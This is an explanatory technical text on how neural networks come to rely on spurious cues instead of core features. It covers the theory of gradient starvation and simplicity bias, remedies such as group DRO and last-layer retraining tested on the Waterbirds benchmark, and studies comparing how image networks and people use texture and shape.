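
Suppose the network now relies on x₃ alone, with a score of s × x₃. The loss is lowest when s = log(0.95/0.05), about 2.94, which corresponds to 95% confidence in every answer. The error signal is then 0.05 on the ordinary examples and 0.95 on the exceptions, and its average is

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095.

Half of this comes from the 5% of examples that are exceptions.

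The ordinary examples push the weight on x₃ up by 0.0475 and the exceptions push it down by the same amount, so the two cancel. The product equals the label in every example, so both groups push its weight up, by 0.095 in total. Training therefore still favours the product, but at the start this push would have been 0.5. If only 1% of examples were exceptions, it would be about 0.02.

This arithmetic predicts a delay, since the push never reaches zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove something stronger under stricter assumptions. Their network starts from small weights and trains on a fresh, very large batch of examples at every step. The share of exceptions must shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs, d, grows. They show that, after about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without x₃, its accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions.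 By then, the network's confidence in x₃ is so high that the error signal from ordinary examples nearly vanishes, and there are too few exceptions to make up for it.

LaBonte and Muthukumar describe this as the spurious feature eventually suppressing the signal. The theorem covers a limited number of training steps and doesn't apply when exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, such as 5%. For that case, they offer simulations and a simplified calculation. In simulations with 100 inputs, the network learned the product when exceptions were common enough. Several units picked it up at around step 500, while others kept responding to x₃.

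The simplified calculation follows a single unit that has already learned x₃. If λ is the share of exceptions, γ = log((1 − λ)/λ), and w₀ is the small starting weight on the product, the product overtakes x₃ after a time of

log(√γ / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ),

measured as the number of steps times the learning rate. The factor 2λ(1 − λ) is the 0.095 from above. With w₀ = 0.001, the time is about 27 for 5% of exceptions and 84 for 1%.

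Earlier experiments also suggest that an easier cue delays learning of the right one. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on products of more than two inputs, which are harder to learn the more inputs they involve. Even when an easier product agreed with the label 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the right one perfectly. The delay hardly changed as the correlation strengthened up to a threshold, then rose steeply. A shortcut almost as complex as the right product still slowed learning. The shortcut also remained in the network afterwards, mostly in units separate from those for the right product, which helps explain why retraining only the last layer can reduce reliance on it.

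These networks also had an unlimited supply of new examples. With a fixed training set, a large network can memorise the exceptions one by one. The exceptions then produce no more error, which removes the training signal for learning the product. Qiu and colleagues found that slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse performance when data were limited.

### Simplicity, starvation and availability

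Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) give an example of this failure in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as the cue allows. One input in their data predicted the label with 95% accuracy using a single threshold. Each of the other inputs predicted it perfectly but needed six thresholds, because the two classes alternated across seven bands.

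The trained networks scored 94% to 95% on new examples and between 98% and almost 100% on the training examples, which suggests that they had memorised most of the exceptions. When the researchers shuffled the simple input among the examples, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks had learned nothing useful from the perfect cues. Yet the same networks reached 100% when trained without the simple input.

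Shah and colleagues call this tendency simplicity bias. Other researchers had used the idea to explain why neural networks generalise well, since simple rules are less likely to fit noise. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, it made the networks less accurate even on data of the kind they were trained on. Neither combining the predictions of several networks nor adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause errors) removed the bias. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, object that this line of work had no general definition of a feature, so it had to rely on datasets where the features were obvious. They supply a definition for networks with one hidden layer.

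A second account concerns the shrinking error signal. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined it formally in *Gradient Starvation*. They approximated a network as a linear function of its weights, split what it can learn into separate directions, or features, and assigned each a strength. In their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. They proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength under cross-entropy, the family of losses that includes the logistic loss.

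They also propose a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalises large scores instead of large weights. In their equations, this stops the error signal on one example from depending on the others. They tested it on coloured handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test images, and spectral decoupling gave 68.4%. A network trained on grey images, which could not use colour, reached 73.0%. The network with spectral decoupling still learned colour, but it also learned the digits' shapes. The researchers tuned every method using the test conditions, which a developer would not normally know, so these figures are optimistic.

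Gradient starvation is not always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that ignoring the weaker cues may protect a network from overfitting if the strongest cue still works when the network is deployed.

Colour was the better predictor of the label during training on the coloured digits, whereas x₃ is the worse predictor in the XOR problem. The researchers had deliberately corrupted a quarter of the labels, so the shape of a digit predicted its label with at most 75% accuracy. Training could therefore have favoured colour even if both cues had been equally easy to learn.

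*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates these two influences. A cue's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The paper criticises the notion of strength in *Gradient Starvation* for mixing the two. In the XOR problem, multiplying x₃ by 10 in every example makes it more available but no more predictive, since it is still right 95% of the time. The gradient on its weight becomes 10 times larger, and each change in that weight has 10 times the effect on the score, so the score initially moves 100 times as fast.

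Hermann and colleagues ran a similar experiment with two cues that each needed only one straight boundary. The core cue was 90% accurate and the shortcut 85%, but they amplified the shortcut by a factor of 64. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, even though that classifier also makes some use of the weaker cue when the two are correlated. Deeper networks relied on it even more. In another test the cues were the colours of a circle and a square, and an image network relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle covered four times the area of the square. This may be one reason networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the animal does.

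Simplicity in Shah and colleagues' sense is one of several sources of availability, but it can't explain these results because both cues were equally simple. Hermann and colleagues found almost no excess reliance on the shortcut in models that were linear in their inputs, whereas Pezeshki and colleagues proved starvation for networks that are linear in their weights. These findings are compatible, because a network can be linear in its weights and still respond nonlinearly to its inputs.

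Availability is harder to separate from predictivity outside controlled data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the label. If so, a measurement on a trained network may not show whether the network used a cue because it was available or because it was predictive.

### Larger steps and noisier training

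The training settings matter as well as the data. Barsbey and colleagues varied the learning rate across artificial problems, altered images and photographs, usually training until the network got every training example right. Higher rates consistently reduced reliance on spurious features, up to the point where training broke down. The effect also appeared in a larger image model already trained on other photographs. High learning rates matched or beat the alternatives tested, including changes to the batch size and penalties on large weights, at producing networks that were both robust and easy to compress.

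They attribute this to overconfidence. Large steps make the scores grow quickly, so a network that relies on the shortcut gives its wrong answers on the exceptions with very high confidence. In the XOR problem, suppose a large step takes s to 6 instead of 2.94. The error signal is then about 0.0025 on ordinary examples and 0.9975 on exceptions, and the exceptions account for about 99% of the loss. The push on x₃ is now −0.048, so training reduces the network's reliance on it. The push towards the product is 0.052, which is lower than before, so in this simple case the large step helps by weakening the shortcut and does not directly speed up learning of the core feature.

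Across datasets, networks whose loss had at some point been most dominated by the exceptions did best on balanced test data. That fits the proposed mechanism but doesn't prove it, and Barsbey and colleagues say they are far from a complete explanation. High learning rates also don't work in every case. Shah and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and two other settings in their experiments with a 95% cue, and the networks with the best validation scores still relied only on that cue.

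Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, model randomness in training by treating the examples as players whose strategies reinforce either a part of the network that detects the core feature or a part that detects the shortcut. In their model, training on the whole dataset at every step favours the shortcut, while small random batches favour the core feature. In an experiment with coloured digits, smaller batches also reduced reliance on colour, but adding noise to the images increased it.

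This need not contradict the proof that batch training learns the shortcut first, because LaBonte and Muthukumar require batches so large that the randomness between them hardly matters. That makes their training more like training on the whole dataset. Li and colleagues also use squared loss and assume that the parts for both cues already exist, so their theory does not explain how a network learns to detect the core feature.

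### Equal scores from different rules

In the XOR problem, relying on x₃ lowers accuracy by five points, and an ordinary test would show that a better rule is possible. If x₃ always equalled the label, the x₃ rule and the XOR rule would both score 100%, and the test could not distinguish them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

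Researchers trained the same kind of network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights. The models scored almost the same on the usual test but differed much more on stress tests, which deliberately change one condition. One stress test used photographs that had been corrupted, for example by pixelation. Another tested a detector of diabetic eye disease on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. A developer who picks the model with the best ordinary score may therefore be choosing almost at random among models that will perform very differently in use.

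In the XOR theorem's setting, by contrast, nearly every random start leads to the same shortcut. Retraining with a new seed can reveal a rule that varies between runs, but not a shortcut that every run learns.

Larger calculations alone would not extend these results to large networks. The pushes of 0.45 and zero apply to an untrained network, but developers often start with one that has already learned from other data and may detect the core feature from the start. Real data can also contain several shortcuts, and *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* finds that its measure of availability can miss one that the network learns later than the others. Qiu and colleagues report similar learning curves in coloured digits and in birds pasted onto backgrounds, but researchers had also chosen and paired the two cues in those datasets. Nobody has a complete list of the cues in an ordinary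 collection of photographs or text, so developers cannot calculate the equivalent of 0.095 before training.

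## Bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, and remedies tested on them

To compare remedies for spurious correlations, researchers need data in which they know the misleading cue, but lists of +1s and −1s are very unlike photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of real photographs and pasted onto real scenery. This let them control how often each kind of bird appeared on each kind of background.

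### The Waterbirds dataset

The birds come from an existing collection of photographs that records each bird's species and exact outline. Sagawa and colleagues labelled seabirds (such as gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class are on the matching background.

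The two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports the accuracies below for a network with ordinary training.

| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.6% |

The network would score 97.3% if the test images had the same mixture of groups as the training images, and about 86% if every bird were equally likely to appear on either background. Its worst-group accuracy is 72.6%.

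Accuracy on waterbirds on land would be very noisy if the test set had only a few dozen such images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore split each class evenly between the backgrounds in the test set, and weighted the groups by their training shares when they reported average accuracy. They split the validation set, the held-out images used to choose settings such as the learning rate, in the same way. They point out that a real project's validation set would usually be as skewed as its training data, which would make those settings harder to choose.

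Their network was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. With the usual settings and long training, it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but its worst-group accuracy on test images was only 60.0%. It had apparently memorised the exceptions, as networks can in the XOR problem when the training set is fixed. Liu and colleagues got 72.6% partly because they chose their settings by worst-group accuracy.

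### Minimising the largest group loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, and waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of them. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest average loss:

max over groups g of (1/n_g) × [sum of the losses on the images in g],

where n_g is the number of training images in group g. Sagawa and colleagues do this by giving each group a weight q_g and repeating three steps:

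1. Draw a group at random, draw an image from it, and compute the loss ℓ on that image.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where η is a small constant, and rescale all the group weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network by gradient descent as usual, but multiply the size of the step by q_g.

Suppose η is 0.01 and the loss on one group stays 1 higher than on another. Each time the procedure draws both groups once, the ratio of the harder group's weight to the other's grows by about 1%. After 100 such rounds, the ratio has grown by a factor of 2.7, so images from the harder group now change the network's parameters much more.

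Group DRO did not work well with the usual settings. A large network can fit every training image, and once the loss is close to zero on all of them, no group has a high loss left to reduce. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 76.9%.

Sagawa and colleagues then kept the networks from fitting the training set perfectly, for example by making the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger than usual. With that penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds, while ordinary training fell to 21.3%. Neither network could fit every image, and ordinary training allowed more errors on the small groups because they barely affect the average.

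Models also memorise small groups more easily, so the training loss for these groups understates their test loss. To correct for this, the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant they tuned. This term is almost eight times larger for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%. A wider search over settings gave 91.4%, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training.

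Sagawa and colleagues achieved much of this gain with a simpler method, drawing images from all four groups equally often, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds. But on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, equal sampling scored 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training at 66.4% and far below group DRO at 77.7%. Equal sampling fixes each group's weight in advance, so it can overemphasise a small group that the network already fits well.

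Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, which is expensive for a large dataset, but the labels don't have to be perfect. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it used the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training.

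### Finding the exceptions through the network's errors

Just Train Twice, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, does without group labels on the training images. It relies on ordinary training learning the background early, so that a network's early mistakes tend to be on images where the background misleads. The method has two stages:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited number of passes through the data, and collect the training images that it gets wrong in an error set E.
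2. Train a new network to minimise u × [sum of the losses on E] + [sum of the losses on all other images], where u is a number greater than 1.

The first stage must stop early, because a network that has memorised the training data makes no errors on it. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.6% to 86.7%. This closed three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, the same fraction as the average over the paper's four datasets.

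The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. About half of the set was waterbirds on water, whose background is not misleading. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network got these wrong because waterbirds are rare in the training data. They were still useful, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group barely changed worst-group accuracy (86%). The method therefore seems to work by changing the balance between groups rather than by finding especially informative images.

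Liu and colleagues' method still needs some group labels. They chose the number of passes, the factor u and other settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires a background label for each validation image. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. With only 119 labeled validation images, the method still scored 86.9%, but with half as many it dropped to 76.0%.

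### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO and Just Train Twice both change how the whole network learns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, leave most of an ordinary network as it is. Its earlier layers turn an image x into a list of numbers, z = (z₁, …, z_d), and the last layer combines these into a score,

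w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d + b.

Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Take a small set of images with equal numbers from each group, run them through the network and record z for each.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to these recorded numbers by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

On Waterbirds, the balanced images came from the validation set. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the last step with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the resulting weights. They compare their scores with those from earlier papers:

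| Method | Use of group labels | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Choosing settings | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Group DRO | Training the network and choosing settings | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Fitting the last layer and choosing settings | 92.9% | 94.2% |

Last-layer retraining's lead over group DRO is too small to mean much, but it requires far fewer resources. It needs labels only for the validation images, and fitting the new layer takes minutes on one graphics processor, even for a set of 1.2 million images. All three remedies lower average accuracy because the background helps on 95% of images in the training mixture.

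The method's success suggests that the original network already represented the bird but gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues report that the network's score for a Waterbirds image is roughly the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. If positive scores mean "waterbird", and a gull contributes +1 and a forest −1.5, then a gull in a forest scores −0.5, and the network classifies it as a landbird despite detecting the gull correctly. Reducing the weight on the forest fixes the error without changing how the network detects gulls.

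The researchers tested this more directly by showing networks the same birds on plain grey, without retraining them. A network trained on the usual 95% mixture had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey. A network trained on images whose background always matched the bird scored 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey images from the start.

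These networks may have been able to recognise birds before they were trained on Waterbirds, because ImageNet contains many kinds of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on two-part pictures. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, the easy but misleading cue, and the bottom half showed the object that determined the label. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks misclassified every picture in the worst group of mismatched test pictures. Yet with a new last layer, they could identify the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed digits or clothing.

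A last layer used in this way is a probe, a simple predictor that researchers train on a network's internal activity to see what they can read from it. The probe did less well when the bottom half showed cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1, but it worked for them too if as few as 1% of the training pictures were mismatched.

Last-layer retraining can fail if the network never learned the core feature, or learned it and then lost it. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that no theory yet justifies assuming that a network learns both the core feature and the shortcut, and their theorem describes a case in which the shortcut suppresses the core feature. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. Fitting the new classifier to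 features from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

The method also needs the balanced images, which *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes as a small dataset unaffected by spurious features. Assembling such a dataset requires knowing what those features are.

### Using differences between sources

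Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in the paper with the cows and camels, replaces group labels with a record of where each image came from. The sources, or environments, might be different countries or hospitals. The method looks for a representation of the input for which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. Finding it exactly would mean solving one optimisation problem inside another, so the practical version minimises

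sum over environments e of [R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × f) at w = 1)²],

where R_e is the average loss in environment e, f is the network's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope measures whether multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the scores are too cautious or too confident there.

Suppose the background matches the animal in 80% of pictures from one country and 90% from another. A network that uses only the background gives a score of +s for grass and −s for sand. The loss is lowest at s = log 4 (about 1.39) in the first country and s = log 9 (about 2.20) in the second. On the pooled pictures it is lowest at about s = 1.73, where the slope is 0.087 in the first country and −0.087 in the second, so the penalty is positive. A rule that uses the animal's shape and is right 75% of the time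 in both countries can have a slope of zero in both. If λ is large enough, training selects the shape rule even though it makes more mistakes in each country.

Treating the two countries as the groups in group DRO would not achieve this. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, minimising the largest loss across environments gives a solution that minimising some weighted average of their losses could also have given. In any mixture of these two countries, 80% to 90% of the pictures have matching backgrounds, so the background still helps predict the bird. Group DRO works on Waterbirds because Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups by both bird and background. In two of the four groups the background never matches the bird, and giving those groups more weight breaks the correlation.

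*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses when the method succeeds. In its model, the network sees a mixture of hidden features. Some have the same relationship to the label in every environment, while d others, the unstable features, have a relationship that varies between environments. If both the mixture and the network are linear, the method recovers the right predictor when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, its solution relies on unstable features, and some predictor that uses only unstable features has a lower training loss than the right one.

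This condition is hard to meet. Two countries are enough if only the background varies, but photographs from different countries also differ in cameras, lighting, seasons and much else.

For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that there is always a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised loss and behaves almost exactly like the right one on the training environments. In any environment that is different enough, however, it acts like an ordinary network, and its accuracy is close to zero if the unstable correlations reverse. The proof shows only that such a predictor exists, so training might still find a better one, but we couldn't tell from the penalty or the training data which one it had found.

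### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed invariant risk minimisation, published *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* in 2020. They tested methods for making models work on new sources of data, using seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing settings. They found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art on all seven datasets. They argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its settings. Just Train Twice illustrates the problem, because its accuracy drops sharply when its settings are chosen without group labels.

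This does not contradict the Waterbirds results, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz studied transfer to sources that were absent from training, whereas a Waterbirds network is trained on examples of every group it will be tested on. The best remedies also use the group of each labelled image, and with that information the gain over ordinary training is much larger than the differences due to tuning. Tuning still matters, as ordinary training has scored from 60.0% to 74.9% in the papers described here, excluding runs with unusually strong penalties or very short training.

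A method that does well on Waterbirds may do badly on other benchmarks. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published scores and found that last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, another set of images with varying contexts. Across all methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

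They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with those that pose a similar problem. To measure similarity, they train one network in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on small groups, and compute

K = log [P(correct labels | reweighted network) / P(correct labels | ordinary network)]

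on the worst group of test images. A high K means that the spurious correlation is a large part of what makes the task difficult. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so the two benchmarks disagree at least partly because they measure different things. Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, offer a measure that doesn't require training a classifier first, and report that it agrees with worst-group accuracy on six benchmarks.

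Waterbirds meets all three requirements. MultiNLI fails the third, and ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, fails all three. Ordinary training does almost equally well on every group in ImageNetBG, so a remedy has little to improve.

Bell and colleagues advise developers to compute K for their own data and use whichever method did best on the benchmark with the closest K. In their test, this did at least as well as choosing a method by average score in five of eight cases, but the gains were usually small. This approach also needs group labels. For developers who want a single default, their results support simple methods such as sampling or weighting the groups more evenly, which was among the most consistent approaches across benchmarks, along with group DRO.

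### When nobody has labelled the groups

Sagawa and colleagues made the background the misleading cue in Waterbirds, and everyone who works with the dataset knows this. A score on Waterbirds therefore measures how well a method reduces a network's reliance on a known cue, and is much weaker evidence about cues that nobody has noticed. The "worst group" is only the worst of the four groups that the researchers defined, so a network with a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% might fail on most birds in flight without the score showing it.

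Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove a related result about group DRO. For any division of the data into groups, at least one group can be omitted such that either ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups, or group DRO has a solution that is worse for the omitted group than ordinary training. The theorem doesn't establish how often this harm occurs with real data, but it shows that protecting the known groups can harm an unknown one.

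They propose a method called MARLA that can run without any group labels. Like last-layer retraining, it starts from an ordinary network and the numbers z that its earlier layers produce:

1. Train the network on 80% of the training data, and run it on the other 20%.
2. Give each of these held-out examples a weight proportional to e^(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network assigned to the correct label and γ is a constant. Examples that the network gets badly wrong receive the most weight.
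3. Find the k directions in which z varies most among the weighted examples.
4. Learn a correction that depends only on those k directions, and add it to the network's original scores.

With two classes and k = 10, the correction has 20 parameters, while a full last layer for a ResNet-50 has about 4,000. Having so few parameters limits how much the correction can overfit a small number of errors.

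Gourabathina and colleagues compared MARLA with 24 other methods on seven datasets. In one comparison, they used no group labels at all and chose settings by accuracy on the worst class instead. MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five datasets and was within 0.9 percentage points of the best on the other two. On two sets of hospital records, it beat ordinary training by 0.9 and 6.1 points. Just Train Twice did substantially worse than ordinary training on one of these sets, which is further evidence that its earlier scores depended on group labels.

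The Waterbirds scores from 2019 to 2022 are now mainly of historical interest. Gourabathina and colleagues still use a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, so their results can be compared with older ones but don't show how the remedies would rank on current models. They cite work that applies similar low-dimensional corrections to vision-language models, which take both images and text. Such models train on much broader data and can pick up many associations from it, like the 124 in the SpuriVerse collection. A test with one planted background covers very few of these.

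MARLA and Just Train Twice both rely on examples where a misleading cue gives the wrong answer. The early COVID-19 datasets contained no such examples, because an X-ray's source always matched its label. A network that recognised the source would have made no errors for either method to use.

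## Object recognition by texture and by patterns people cannot see

In ordinary animal photographs, as in the early COVID-19 datasets, different cues occur together. A cat's outline nearly always comes with a cat's fur, so a network can rely on either one without making errors that reveal which it uses. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) therefore made pictures in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin.

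They studied convolutional networks, which were then the standard kind for images. These networks pass small pattern detectors over the whole picture and combine the responses layer by layer. Many researchers believed that the networks assemble edges into parts, and parts into the overall shape of an object. But others had noticed that the networks could classify pictures even when the object's overall shape was not intact, and that they did badly on sketches, which have shape but no texture.

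### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as animal skin or many bottles side by side. The pictures covered 16 categories, and all four networks in the study classified every picture correctly. They then combined the objects and textures into 1,280 "cue-conflict" images using style transfer, a method that redraws one picture with the texture of another.

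People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers calculated

shape share = S / (S + T),

where S is the number of answers that matched the object's shape and T the number that matched its texture. Answers that matched neither did not count.

The shape share was 95.9% for people, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 assigned 64% confidence to "Indian elephant", and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat.

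One likely reason is that ImageNet, which all four networks had trained on, requires little knowledge of shape. Geirhos and colleagues also tested BagNets, networks that process a picture only as small separate patches and can't use the arrangement of distant parts. With patches 9 pixels wide, a BagNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. With 33-pixel patches it reached 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Once a network has learned the local patterns, learning whole outlines can reduce its loss only slightly.

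The researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a cue. Trained and tested on these pictures, the BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored 10.0% and a ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. This ResNet-50 had a shape share of 81% on the cue-conflict images, compared with 22% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

Training only on repainted pictures lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50's first guess on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs brought accuracy to 76.7%, slightly above the original figure, and also made the network better at locating objects. The network trained only on repainted pictures was more accurate on images with almost every type of distortion tested, except blurring.

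Geirhos and colleagues credited these gains to the use of shape. But *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that repainting may improve robustness independently of shape, and that neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues also object to the cue-conflict test. The texture pictures contained colours and pieces of outline, so a network that called a boat with chair texture a "chair" may have recognised fragments of chairs. Style transfer also spread the texture over the background, so it covered more of the image than the object's shape did. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

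Their more general objection is that a forced choice measures which cue a network follows when two conflict, but the network might still recognize objects well without the cue it prefers. They therefore took 800 ordinary photographs, weakened one cue at a time, and measured how much of their original accuracy networks and 20 human participants kept.

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. In their tests, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut each picture into nine squares and shuffled them, which breaks up the overall outline. Using 36 squares also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels, and the network then kept only 28%, while people kept 76%.

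The comparison between people and networks is stronger evidence than the comparison between cues, because the edits were not equally severe. By the researchers' measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left only about 18% of the shape. A filter that removed as much texture as shuffling removed shape might have reduced the networks' accuracy much more. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet, which a network trained on ordinary photographs has never seen.

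The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A patch showing an eye and some fur contains both local shape and texture, and Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture full of bottles as a texture. An earlier paper, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, found that networks can use short edges and the relations between them, but seem insensitive to the overall shape they form.

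Newer training methods reduce the dependence on local shape. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on the 36 shuffled squares, and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, kept 65%. EfficientNet and MobileNet variants still depended heavily on local shape. Models trained on both images and text came closest to the human pattern.

### Preference and ability

A shape share can also hide a large difference in ability. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports a test using computer-modeled objects covered in the wrong texture. When only the outline conveyed the shape, five leading networks classified objects correctly by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%. People, who were told which cue to use, were right about the shape in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%.

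People recognised the shape two and a half times as often as the networks did, although shape answers made up a similar share of the total for both, at 61% for people and 56% for the networks. The instructions make the human share hard to interpret as a preference, but the difference in accuracy is too large to dismiss. The paper notes that people's accuracy on shape alone was higher than the networks' accuracy on shape and texture combined.

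In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a much larger comparison in *iScience*. The news agency dpa-AFX describes it in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*. The researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks of many designs. Some were solid black silhouettes, some were textures without an outline, and others were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept the details but destroyed the overall shape.

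None of the networks reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and people consistently did better than the networks when only the silhouette could identify the object. Models trained on both images and text were more like people overall, but not when the overall shape was the only cue or when the researchers disrupted it. This limits what Burgert and colleagues' finding about such models implies, because a model can cope with shuffled squares about as well as a person and still be much worse at recognising a silhouette.

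In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "window grille" or "chain mail". Those answers describe the crosses reasonably well, so this experiment again measures preference. The plain silhouettes are better evidence of a missing ability because they contain no competing pattern. But they also look very unlike photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues had moved from silhouettes to cue-conflict images partly because networks often fail on any unfamiliar kind of picture.

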